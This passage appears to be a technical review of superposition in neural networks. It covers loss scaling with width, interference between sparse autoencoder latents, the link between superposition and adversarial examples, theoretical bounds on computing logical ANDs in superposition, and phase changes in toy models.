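They trained almost the same toy model as Elhage and colleagues, with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Some features were much more frequent than others, and on average one was active at a time. They adjusted the weight decay to control superposition without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay shrank the directions of less frequent features to zero length, while a reversed version moved the length of every direction towards 1.

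With strong weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones, and ignored the rest. Liu and colleagues call this weak superposition. The loss is then roughly 4/3 times the total frequency of the ignored features, so how quickly it falls with width depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, then in the ideal case the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α - 1), where m is the width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13 percent. When frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss didn't follow a power law.

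With the reversed weight decay, every feature received a direction, and the errors came from overlap between directions. Liu and colleagues call this strong superposition. A false reading is proportional to the overlap that causes it, so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which is about 1/m for a network of width m. When they fitted the loss to 1/m^a, a was 1.01 for exponential feature frequencies, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for linear ones. Doubling the width roughly halves the loss, almost regardless of the data. At a given width, networks with stronger superposition also had a lower loss.

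When frequencies are very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the loss falls faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues could describe this change but not derive it. Guo and colleagues, who worked with many more active features, found the 1/m decline only above a critical width, where the network begins to represent every feature. In both studies, having more features active at once raised the loss but didn't change how the loss depended on width.

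### Token vectors in four model families

A language model's output layer contains one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores each candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activation vector. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its vector as the feature's direction. They examined four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), GPT-2, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion).

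All the models have far more tokens than dimensions, and no token's vector has zero length, so the output layers meet the definition of strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. The mean squared overlap between token vectors also fell roughly as 1/m, but the measurements were so noisy that the researchers didn't fit a line to them.

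They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that extra width doesn't remove, such as the unpredictability of language. The researchers fitted a separate L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection, but the same C and a for all of them. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla family, they used published results. The loss of these models falls with the number of parameters to the power of 0.35, and the number of parameters grows with the width to the power of 2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives a = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values of a are close to 1, though each is below it by about twice the stated uncertainty.

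The overlap result is informative because 1/m is only a minimum, and the average overlap would be much larger if the token vectors lay in a few tight clusters. But random vectors would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the result doesn't show that training arranged the tokens to limit interference.

The result for the loss is harder to attribute to superposition, because the wider models in these families usually have more layers too, and some of the improvement must come from better processing in those layers. Liu and colleagues argue that developers choose width and depth so that the errors from limited width and limited processing shrink at a similar rate, but they acknowledge that they don't know how the processing error depends on depth. The toy model's squared error also differs from a language model's loss, and the researchers connect the two with an approximation that holds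 when overlaps are small. Training models of different widths but the same depth would be a more direct test.

None of this measures the features in a model's hidden layers, where hundreds may be active at once. The bound on overlap would still apply there, but the amount of crosstalk also depends on which features are active together.

### Overlap and interference in Pythia-160M

Two features can overlap without interfering if they are never active at the same time. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure what they call effective interference between the latents of a sparse autoencoder. For latents i and j, it is

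(dᵢ · dⱼ) × (how often both are active) × (the average product of their activities when they are)

If two latents have an overlap of 0.5 but are never active together, the result is zero. If they have an overlap of 0.1 and are active together on 1 percent of inputs, each with an activity of 3, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 3 × 3 = 0.009.

The researchers trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active at a time. During training, the squared overlap across the dictionary rose, while the squared effective interference peaked and then fell. A dictionary's average overlap therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much its latents interfere.

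The difference arises because overlap depends on which latents occur together. In the most restricted autoencoders, where the encoder and decoder shared their weights and had no bias, pairs that were often and strongly active together had an overlap near zero. Elhage and colleagues similarly found that features that occurred together were nearly perpendicular in toy networks with enough dimensions. Adding a bias or a separate encoder allowed many of these autoencoder pairs to have positive overlap. The bias then worked much as it does in the toy model, with a learned value close to the one needed to cancel the average crosstalk on a latent when that latent was active.

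Autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights, the more common design, had a great deal of interference. The squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of a term for each latent and a term for each pair of latents. The absolute values of the pair terms added up to 40 to 50 percent of the average squared length. Positive terms outweighed negative ones, leaving a net share of 15 to 25 percent. A positive term means that two latents push the reconstruction in a similar direction, which doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Each latent's encoder vector was nearly perpendicular to the dictionary vectors of other latents that were often active at the same time. An autoencoder can therefore read two latents separately even if their dictionary vectors overlap.

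These findings undermine the simple crosstalk estimate, which assumes that a feature overlaps with the features it often occurs with as much as with any other. The estimate is too high if features that often occur together are perpendicular, and if they overlap positively, the interference isn't random noise. But the measured interference varied with the autoencoder's design even though all the autoencoders described the same activations, so it is partly a property of the autoencoder. Costa and Tolooshams point out that it doesn't measure interference between the model's true features. For example, if a single feature were split into several latents, those latents would appear to interfere strongly with one another.

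### Many small changes at once

The crosstalk estimate applies to ordinary inputs, where interference from different features partly cancels, but an attacker can choose an input for which all the interference pushes in the same direction. Suppose the attacker wants to change the reading of one feature in the layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, without changing the feature itself. The squared overlaps between this feature and the other 9,999 sum to about 9. If the attacker changes each of the others in proportion to its overlap, and the combined change has length ε, the reading moves by ε × √9 = 3ε, while a typical feature changes by only about 0.01ε. Without superposition, changing the other features would not affect the reading.

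Interference could explain adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy model became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes as superposition formed, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there were already compelling explanations that don't involve it.

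Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They first trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, on data of varying sparsity. Sparser data led to more superposition and usually to greater vulnerability, although networks that stored their features as antipodal pairs were less vulnerable than the trend would suggest.

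The researchers then used adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked inputs. The resulting networks were more robust to attack and stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained normally on data of the same density. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large after adversarial training. Some networks were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so how features overlap seems to matter as well as how many there are.

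### Robust image classifiers

Researchers have no direct way to change the amount of superposition in an ordinary trained network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training for robustness reduces it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer features should be easier to reconstruct.

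The inference is uncertain because activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the layer had more features than dimensions. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measure is indirect, but they know of no other change that would explain the result.

Attacked images also activated more latents than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from about 126 latents to 351 after projected gradient descent, a strong attack that alters the image in many small steps. In earlier stages it rose by 10 to 40 percent. This would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But attacked images are unlike those the autoencoders were trained on, which could also make more latents active.

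Another group found that robust networks don't always have less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features in a layer from how evenly the total activity is spread over an autoencoder's latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the activity, the estimate is

exp(-Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active latents count as four features, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, the estimated number of features is close to one. Dividing this estimate by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

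Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to several kinds of image classifier before and after adversarial training. The training reduced the number of features on difficult tasks or in small networks. On simple tasks in networks with plenty of capacity, it increased the number, even though the networks became more robust. Gorton and Lewis's result may belong to the first group, because ImageNet is a difficult task for a network as small as ResNet18. The increase is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a network becomes robust by reducing superposition, unless the additional features had their own dimensions. This measure can't show whether they did, because it doesn't account for the overlap between directions.

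### Attacks on the final layer

The final layer of a classifier can be studied without an autoencoder, because its features are known. The layer has one weight vector for each class, and the score for a class is the dot product of its weight vector and the activation vector. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compressed the activations into a few dimensions just before this layer. When there are fewer dimensions than classes, the class vectors have to overlap.

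The first experiment used an artificial task. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent with two classes to 75.8 percent with four and 11.1 percent with eight.

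The attacks also closely matched the ones that Stevinson and colleagues had calculated from the class vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Their formula gives the direction in which the difference between two class scores grows fastest, and the attack method searches for much the same direction, so in a linear network like this one the two should agree with or without superposition. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability.

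Their main test on real images used a vision transformer and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each attack could change a pixel's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 2. If an attack makes the model classify a truck as a car, it should also raise or lower the scores of the other eight classes, depending on how their vectors overlap with the direction from "truck" to "car". The researchers compared these predicted changes with the actual ones.

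| Dimensions before the final layer | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the class vectors overlap strongly, their arrangement predicts what an attack does to the other classes. This also held, less strongly, for three other image datasets. It held in networks without an artificial bottleneck too, if strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions they used. As this number fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

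But the last column of the table doesn't show the improvement seen in the artificial task. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the average overlap is a fifth as large as with two, yet the attacks remain about as effective. They reduce accuracy from 89.1 to 13.8 percent, an even larger proportional drop than the one from 57.6 to 11.5 with two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width, so the vulnerability isn't simply due to too little capacity. That is reasonable, but the same numbers show that overlap in the final layer can't be the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable. The attacks must exploit something in the earlier layers, which could be superposition or something else.

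The experiments also suggest why an attack designed for one network often works on another. In the artificial task, networks trained on uncorrelated features arranged their classes differently each time, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent transferred. Image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10 also arranged their class vectors in similar ways, but this similarity disappeared when training started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. The resulting model classified the CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, and its class vectors were about equally far apart, in an order that varied from run to run.

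### Other explanations of adversarial examples

A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without superposition. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks are largely linear. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, changing every pixel slightly in the direction of its weight's sign can change the sum a lot. This would happen even if the neuron detected a single feature and shared it with no other neuron. In the toy model, an attacker changes the features directly, so a change to one feature can affect the readings of others only through overlap. An attacker on an image classifier changes pixels instead, and the effects of those changes can also add up in the weighted sums of the first layers.

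Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples arise from the data. Images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right class, and a small change can reverse them. As evidence, they trained a network on images attacked to look like the wrong class and labelled as that class. The network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the attacks must have contained useful information about the class. Gorton and Lewis instead interpret the attacks as activating interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. Both accounts fit the experiment, which predates the second account.

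The two explanations lead to different predictions for a network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Such a network should be hard to attack if superposition is the main cause, but it should remain vulnerable if the cause is fragile patterns in the data, because it would still learn those patterns. The classifiers with ten dimensions for ten classes don't show which explanation is right, because only their final layer has enough dimensions.

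## Do networks compute on features in superposition?

The toy models described so far only store features and return them. A layer in a real network also has to compute new features from old ones, for example to detect "social security" from "social" and "security". Elhage and colleagues claimed in 2022 that a network can do this even when its features share neurons. They suggested that trained networks noisily simulate much larger ones, in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at a time.

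### Absolute values with forty neurons

Their evidence was a third toy model, which has to compute the absolute value of each feature. An active feature now takes a value between -1 and 1, so a feature of -0.6 should give an output of 0.6. The network has one hidden layer of neurons and separate weights for its input and output:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature:

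|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)

One neuron handles positive values and the other negative ones. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 20 percent less important than the one before. Without sharing, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron served a single feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at 0.1. At 0.03, a few neurons each served many of the less important features, and at 0.001 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The outputs remained useful approximations of the absolute values.

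Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others, so they responded most strongly to the first and only weakly to the rest. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

### Two features with unequal weights

In one trained network with only a little superposition, two features, a and b, share a neuron. The neuron has input weights of 2 for a and -1/2 for b, so its activity is ReLU(2a - b/2). Its output weights are 1/2 for |a| and 2 for |b|, the reciprocals of the input weights' magnitudes.

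If a is 1 and b is 0, the neuron's activity is 2. It correctly contributes 1 to the output for |a|, but it also contributes 4 to the output for |b|, which should be zero. If a is 0 and b is -1, the activity is 1/2. The neuron then correctly contributes 1 to |b|, but it also contributes 1/4 to |a|. With input weights of 1 and -1 and output weights of 1, each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's output. The unequal weights make one error four times as large and reduce the other to a quarter of its size.

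A second neuron removes the large false reading by strongly lowering the output for |b| whenever a is positive. If it contributes -5 when a is 1, the total is 4 - 5 = -1, which the ReLU at the output turns into zero. Only the small false reading of 1/4 remains. With equal weights, a second neuron could also cancel one of the false readings, but the other would still be 1, and its squared error would be sixteen times that of the 1/4 reading.

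This works because a and b are rarely active together. If both are 1, the shared neuron contributes 3 to |b|, and the neuron for positive values of b contributes another 1. The inhibition of -5 outweighs them, so the output for |b| is zero when it should be 1.

The network therefore performs a computation, but it uses superposition only in its hidden layer. Each feature still has its own input and output. In a large model, a layer would have to read inputs that are already in superposition and write its outputs in superposition too.

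### All pairs of a thousand features

Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni turned this into a mathematical problem by asking how many neurons it takes to compute many logical ANDs of on/off features at once. The AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to inputs that are themselves in superposition. In its main task, Universal AND, a layer receives m features, at most s of which are active, and has to represent the AND of every pair.

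A single neuron can compute the AND of two features as ReLU(A + B - 1). Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, one for each pair. Alternatively, each neuron can connect to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of -1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both A and B then gives a readout of "A and B".

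Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a 5 percent chance of being connected to any given feature. A typical pair of features then shares 25 neurons. If A, B and C are active, each of the 25 neurons connected to both A and B has an activity of 1, or 2 if it is also connected to C, so their average is about 1.05. If A, C and D are active but B is not, these neurons stay at zero unless they are connected to C or D, and their average is about 0.1. The two averages are easy to tell apart, even though there are only a fiftieth as many neurons as pairs. Some pairs share fewer neurons by chance, so their averages are less reliable.

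Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. They chose this strict standard because a weaker one, that some threshold separates "present" from "absent", doesn't guarantee that the next layer can combine the features. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m if each input has its own dimension, but roughly as √m if the inputs are in superposition.

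These results describe what happens as m becomes very large. The proof for separate inputs uses about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons. With natural logarithms, no constant factor and an ε of 0.5, this is 20 million neurons for 1,000 features, far more than one neuron per pair of features. For a million features it is about 5 billion, far fewer than the 500 billion pairs. The random subsets can work at smaller sizes, as the example shows, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

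Errors also build up from layer to layer, so for deep networks Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce the errors in the readings. Such a network needs a width of roughly m^(2/3)s² to imitate a circuit with m gates in each layer, and it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

### A limit on how much a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds. In its version of the task, the network is assigned m′ pairs of features in a given order and must output only those ANDs, in that order. The same architecture must work for every choice of pairs and order, with only its parameters changing.

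The proof for a network without errors counts the possible tasks. Four features form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to choose three pairs in order, and each choice is a different task. Six bits can distinguish only 64 tasks, so the parameters must contain at least seven bits. In general, the number of bits must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible tasks.

A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so specifying the pair for each AND takes about 38.9 bits. To compute a million chosen ANDs, the parameters must therefore contain at least 38.9 million bits, which is about 4.9 million parameters at 8 bits each. A single square matrix with that many parameters has about 2,200 rows and columns, so the layer needs at least 2,200 neurons.

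The same calculation, run in reverse, limits how many ANDs a layer of a given size can compute. A square matrix for 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million parameters, or 134 million bits at 8 bits each, which is enough for at most about 3.2 million chosen ANDs. The earlier calculation for storage showed that a layer of this width can store at least about 2 trillion features if no more than three are active at once. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the limit on computation, whereas the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with width. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's number of parameters is a good guide to how many features it can compute.

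The limit also holds, apart from constant factors, for networks that give wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. Whether the order of the outputs matters has a larger effect on the limit. If it doesn't matter, the million ANDs in the error-free example need only about 20 million bits.

Universal AND is consistent with the limit, even though it represents every pair with very few neurons. It is a single fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute. That choice is specified by the vectors that read the results, which don't count as part of the network. In the problem that Adler and Shavit study, choosing the instance is part of the problem, as Shi and colleagues put it.

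They also constructed a network that comes close to their limit. In the simplest case, each feature appears in only one AND. Each AND gets a random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed into that set, where a bias of -1 keeps the neurons inactive unless both are present. The network averages over the set, writes the result into a new random code and removes the remaining interference with a threshold. Since this gives exactly 0 or 1, errors don't build up over many layers. Features that appear in many ANDs need a method closer to the one used for Universal AND.

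| Result | Task | Active inputs | Errors allowed | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | all pairs of m features | at most s | up to ε per reading | about 1/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues, inputs in superposition | all pairs of m features | at most s | up to ε per reading | about √m/ε² |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | m′ chosen pairs | at most 2 | none | about √m′ log m′ |
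| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | m′ chosen pairs | at most 2 | a fixed share of inputs below half | at least about √(m′ log m′) |

The last column omits constant factors and, for Hänni and colleagues, also powers of log m. The lower bound assumes square matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter.

The construction by Adler and Shavit becomes impractical when many features are active. For v active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m. With 20 active inputs, v2ᵛ alone is 21 million. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 active latents at a time.

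### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for such weights in small networks trained on logical tasks. They sorted the weights by sign and found that the networks had learned to assign features to overlapping sets of neurons, much as in the construction. This let them explain several of the networks completely.

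In *Compressed Computation* (2025), another group got a different result for Universal AND. Small networks with a restricted number of neurons learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the theory. The paper also points out that when a toy model's hidden layer is smaller than its input, computation in superposition is hard to distinguish from compressed computation, in which a network does its computation with few neurons by whatever means. The absolute-value model has this problem because its 40 neurons have to carry information about 100 features as well as compute on it.

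A dispute over another toy model shows why the distinction matters. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features. The obvious strategy is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest. If active features are uniform between -1 and 1, the average square of an ignored ReLU is 1/6. Since this strategy ignores half the features, its loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

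*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network had a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons and adds it to the output. The features entered this connection along random directions that overlapped slightly, so a little of every active feature leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs.

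The researchers separated the two jobs and varied the amount of leakage. The network's advantage grew with the leakage, up to a point, and vanished without it. To check whether the leakage had merely helped training find a good way of computing the ReLUs, they took a network trained with leakage and continued its training without it. The loss immediately rose to at least that of the obvious strategy. The neurons' weights also lay mostly along the 50 directions in which the leakage was strongest. The researchers haven't fully worked out how the network operates, but these tests leave little reason to think it beat the obvious strategy by computing extra ReLUs.

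Later experiments removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each. With the usual squared error, it still computed only half of them. Whether training produces computation in superposition can thus depend on the loss, and language models are trained with neither of these losses.

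The absolute-value network has no residual connection, so leakage can't explain its results. It did learn to share neurons when trained with a squared error. One possible reason is that its output has a bias and a ReLU, which can remove false readings, while the network in the dispute has neither.

### Interference weights

If a large model computes in superposition, its weights will include connections that serve no purpose. In the example of three arrows at 120 degrees, A should affect only its own output, but its connection to the output for B has a weight of -1/2. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and study them in small networks like this one.

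In a large model, researchers can calculate the connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one. This connection is the dot product of the direction along which the first layer writes its feature and the direction along which the later layer reads its own. If each layer has 16,000 features in 2,304 dimensions, roughly the size of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, there are 256 million possible connections. If all the directions were random, about 4 million connections would be stronger than 0.05 by chance, and about 400 would be stronger than 0.1. A useful connection with a strength of 0.05 would therefore be very hard to pick out.

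The accidental connections may do little harm, because most features are inactive at any moment and biases can filter out small effects. But they make it harder to understand the model from its weights. An attribution graph avoids much of the problem by tracing how the features active on one input affect one another. With 100 active features in each layer, there are only 10,000 connections to consider, of which about 160 would exceed 0.05 by chance. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding these interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. However, each graph explains only one example. They regard interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a model behaves in general.

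Size alone can't identify interference weights. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports large, confusing connections in a very small but real language model, and uses two other measures. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the function the model computes, and helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when researchers remove that weight alone. Effectiveness identifies some of the interference weights, and the researchers could calculate helpfulness for a subset of weights. Helpfulness matters because an overlap can be useful. In the Wikipedia networks, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" improved the reconstruction.

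Some connections in larger models can be read directly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated which tokens each latent should make more likely in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They selected latents whose top tokens were closely related and removed these latents one at a time. In at least 88 percent of comparisons, this changed the score of the predicted token more than removing a similar latent whose top tokens weren't closely related. The result supports reading the strongest connections of selected latents, but it doesn't measure how many of the other connections are interference.

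### Evidence from large models

There is very little direct evidence that large models compute in superposition. No study appears to have shown both that a layer in a large model computes more separate functions than it has neurons and that later layers use the results.

The closest case is probably the compound words in Pythia. Three neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases together identify "social security", much as averaging several neurons gives the AND of two features, A and B, in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. But they also prove that this AND can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights, by adding the activations of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracting those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. They therefore warn that probes, and perhaps sparse autoencoders, may detect features that the model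 never uses.

Their theory also suggests that deep networks need some form of error correction, so small changes to an activation vector should have little effect on the output. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found this insensitivity in GPT-2 Small. Hänni and colleagues call this only "weak evidence", and a network could be insensitive for reasons unrelated to superposition. They add that real features may not be on/off or sparse, and that their way of looking at neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

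## Are there phase changes in large models, and can training avoid superposition?

If superposition makes a trained network hard to analyze, the obvious alternative is to train one without it. Elhage and colleagues saw reason to hope this was possible because superposition appeared abruptly in the toy model as features became rarer. An abrupt change would mean that under some conditions a network has no superposition at all, so training could in principle eliminate it. This hope depends on whether the change is in fact abrupt, whether anything like it happens in large models, and what would have to be given up to keep a network free of superposition.

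### Ignored, shared or separate

The toy model can ignore a feature, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own. To find out what determines the outcome, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the others. The resulting phase diagram shows what happens to the second feature at each combination of importance and density.

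They compared this map with one calculated from three fixed arrangements: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, or storing both as an antipodal pair. According to the earlier calculation, the pair beats storing only the first feature when the density p is below 4I/(2 + 5I), where I is the second feature's importance. By the same reasoning, it beats storing only the second when p is below 4/(5 + 2I). At a density of 0.3, the network should therefore store only the first feature if the second's importance is below 0.24, both if it is between 0.24 and about 4.2, and only the second if it is higher. At densities above 4/7, the pair is never the best choice, so the network should switch directly from storing only the first feature to storing only the second when the second's importance passes 1.

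The switch is abrupt because the loss curves of two arrangements cross. For two equally important features at a density of 4/7, dropping one and storing both give the same loss, 0.109. The lowest possible loss is continuous at this point, but its slope jumps. Raising the density by 0.01 adds about 0.0038 to the loss just below the crossing and only about 0.0005 just above it. The best weights also jump, from (1, -1) to (1, 0). Physicists call such a change first-order. In physics, strictly, a phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, but Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" more loosely for any discontinuous change.

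A second diagram covers three features in two dimensions, where the first two have an importance of 1 and the third varies. The first two features can now form a pair in one dimension and leave the other to the third, which makes it much easier for a feature to have a dimension to itself. By the same formulas, at a density of 0.1, one of two features in a single dimension would need to be more than 17 times as important as the other to have it alone. With three features in two dimensions, it only has to be slightly more important than the other two. The calculated version of this diagram leaves out the arrangement in which all three features share the plane, as the arrows at 120 degrees do.

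In a comment printed with the paper, Redwood Research found that the outcome depends on the activation function. This also applies to the phase diagrams, so the data alone don't determine the boundaries. In another comment, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly and showed that some of the changes are smooth. As the density varies, the best weights can change gradually from one kind of solution to another, which explains a blurry region in the trained diagram near the point where the three outcomes meet. The change from the antipodal pair to both features pointing the same way, however, seems to be discontinuous. McGrath left out the biases, so his result doesn't settle which changes are smooth in the full model.

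He also found conditions under which the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can be much harder for training to reach. A phase diagram of the best arrangement may therefore not show the arrangement that training usually finds.

### Jumps during training

Abrupt changes also occur while a single network is learning. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of each feature, the share of a dimension it occupies, in a network with many equal features that all ended up in antipodal pairs. The values hardly moved for long periods, then some features jumped from one value to another, sometimes swapping places, and the loss dropped as they did. McGrath suggested that the network could be jumping between his two minima.

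Another network had to represent six features, in two correlated groups of three, in three dimensions. It learned in distinct stages, each of which was a simple geometric change and was visible in the loss. The network first learned roughly what principal component analysis would give, and ended with an octahedron in which features from different groups formed antipodal pairs, though other runs took different routes.

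Chen and colleagues explained why training pauses between such stages. They studied six features in two dimensions, with one feature active at a time, and proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Training slows near a critical point, so the loss plateaus until the network escapes and then drops. A pentagon, which ignores one of the six features, has a loss of 0.069. A hexagon has a loss of 0.048 but is more complex by their measure, because it also has to fix the direction and bias of the sixth feature. In their experiments, training moved from simple, high-loss arrangements to more complex ones with lower loss.

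The same paper describes a second kind of transition, which depends on the amount of data. In Bayesian statistics, one keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. With few examples, simple arrangements are more probable even if they fit the data worse. The theory predicted that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 600 examples, and in simulations the change came between 600 and 700. The researchers never saw ordinary training go from a pentagon to a hexagon, so not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. They conjecture, however, that every transition during training corresponds to a Bayesian one.

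These experiments were set up in ways that favour the transitions they were designed to show. One set of runs started close to a square so that plateaus would be easy to see, and the other started from samples of the Bayesian calculation. Nobody trains a language model in either way. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps by individual features. This is hard to test from the loss alone, because thousands of small drops at different times would look just like a gradual decline.

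### From storing examples to storing features

The original experiments generated new data throughout training, so the network never saw the same example twice. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the toy model on a fixed set of examples. The data had 10,000 features, each with a density of 0.001, and the model in the main experiment had only two hidden dimensions. They also scaled every example to the same length, which makes examples easier to memorise.

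When trained on few examples, the network stored the examples themselves in superposition. Their activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the feature directions showed no apparent pattern. When trained on many examples, it stored features in superposition instead, arranging five of the 10,000 as a pentagon and largely ignoring the rest.

In between, neither pattern was clear, and as training data increased, the loss on new data rose before it fell again, an effect known as double descent. Double descent also appeared in networks with more dimensions.

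Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages, although in his networks the features appeared at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000. This transition moved when he changed the density but not when he changed the weight decay. Networks began to learn features once the data contained each feature roughly ten times, presumably because a feature has to appear in several combinations before the network can separate it from the features that appear with it. The pattern was less clean with more than two dimensions. The weight decay result counts against the idea that the transition occurs because weight decay limits the size of the weights, leaving the network without room for more examples.

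Repeating an example can undo the change. In one network trained on 30,000 examples, a single example that appeared five times replaced one of the five features. Language models also see some passages many times and some facts only a handful of times, so a single model might store both individual examples and features. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to real models.

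### A gradual change in wide networks

The abrupt changes appear in networks with few features, or when we follow one feature at a time. Guo and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 features and found that widening them produced a gradual change.

In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, even though they were all statistically identical. The represented features had directions of considerable length, while the others had almost none. As the width increased, the share of represented features rose to 1 and then stayed there, in a continuous transition from partial to full representation.

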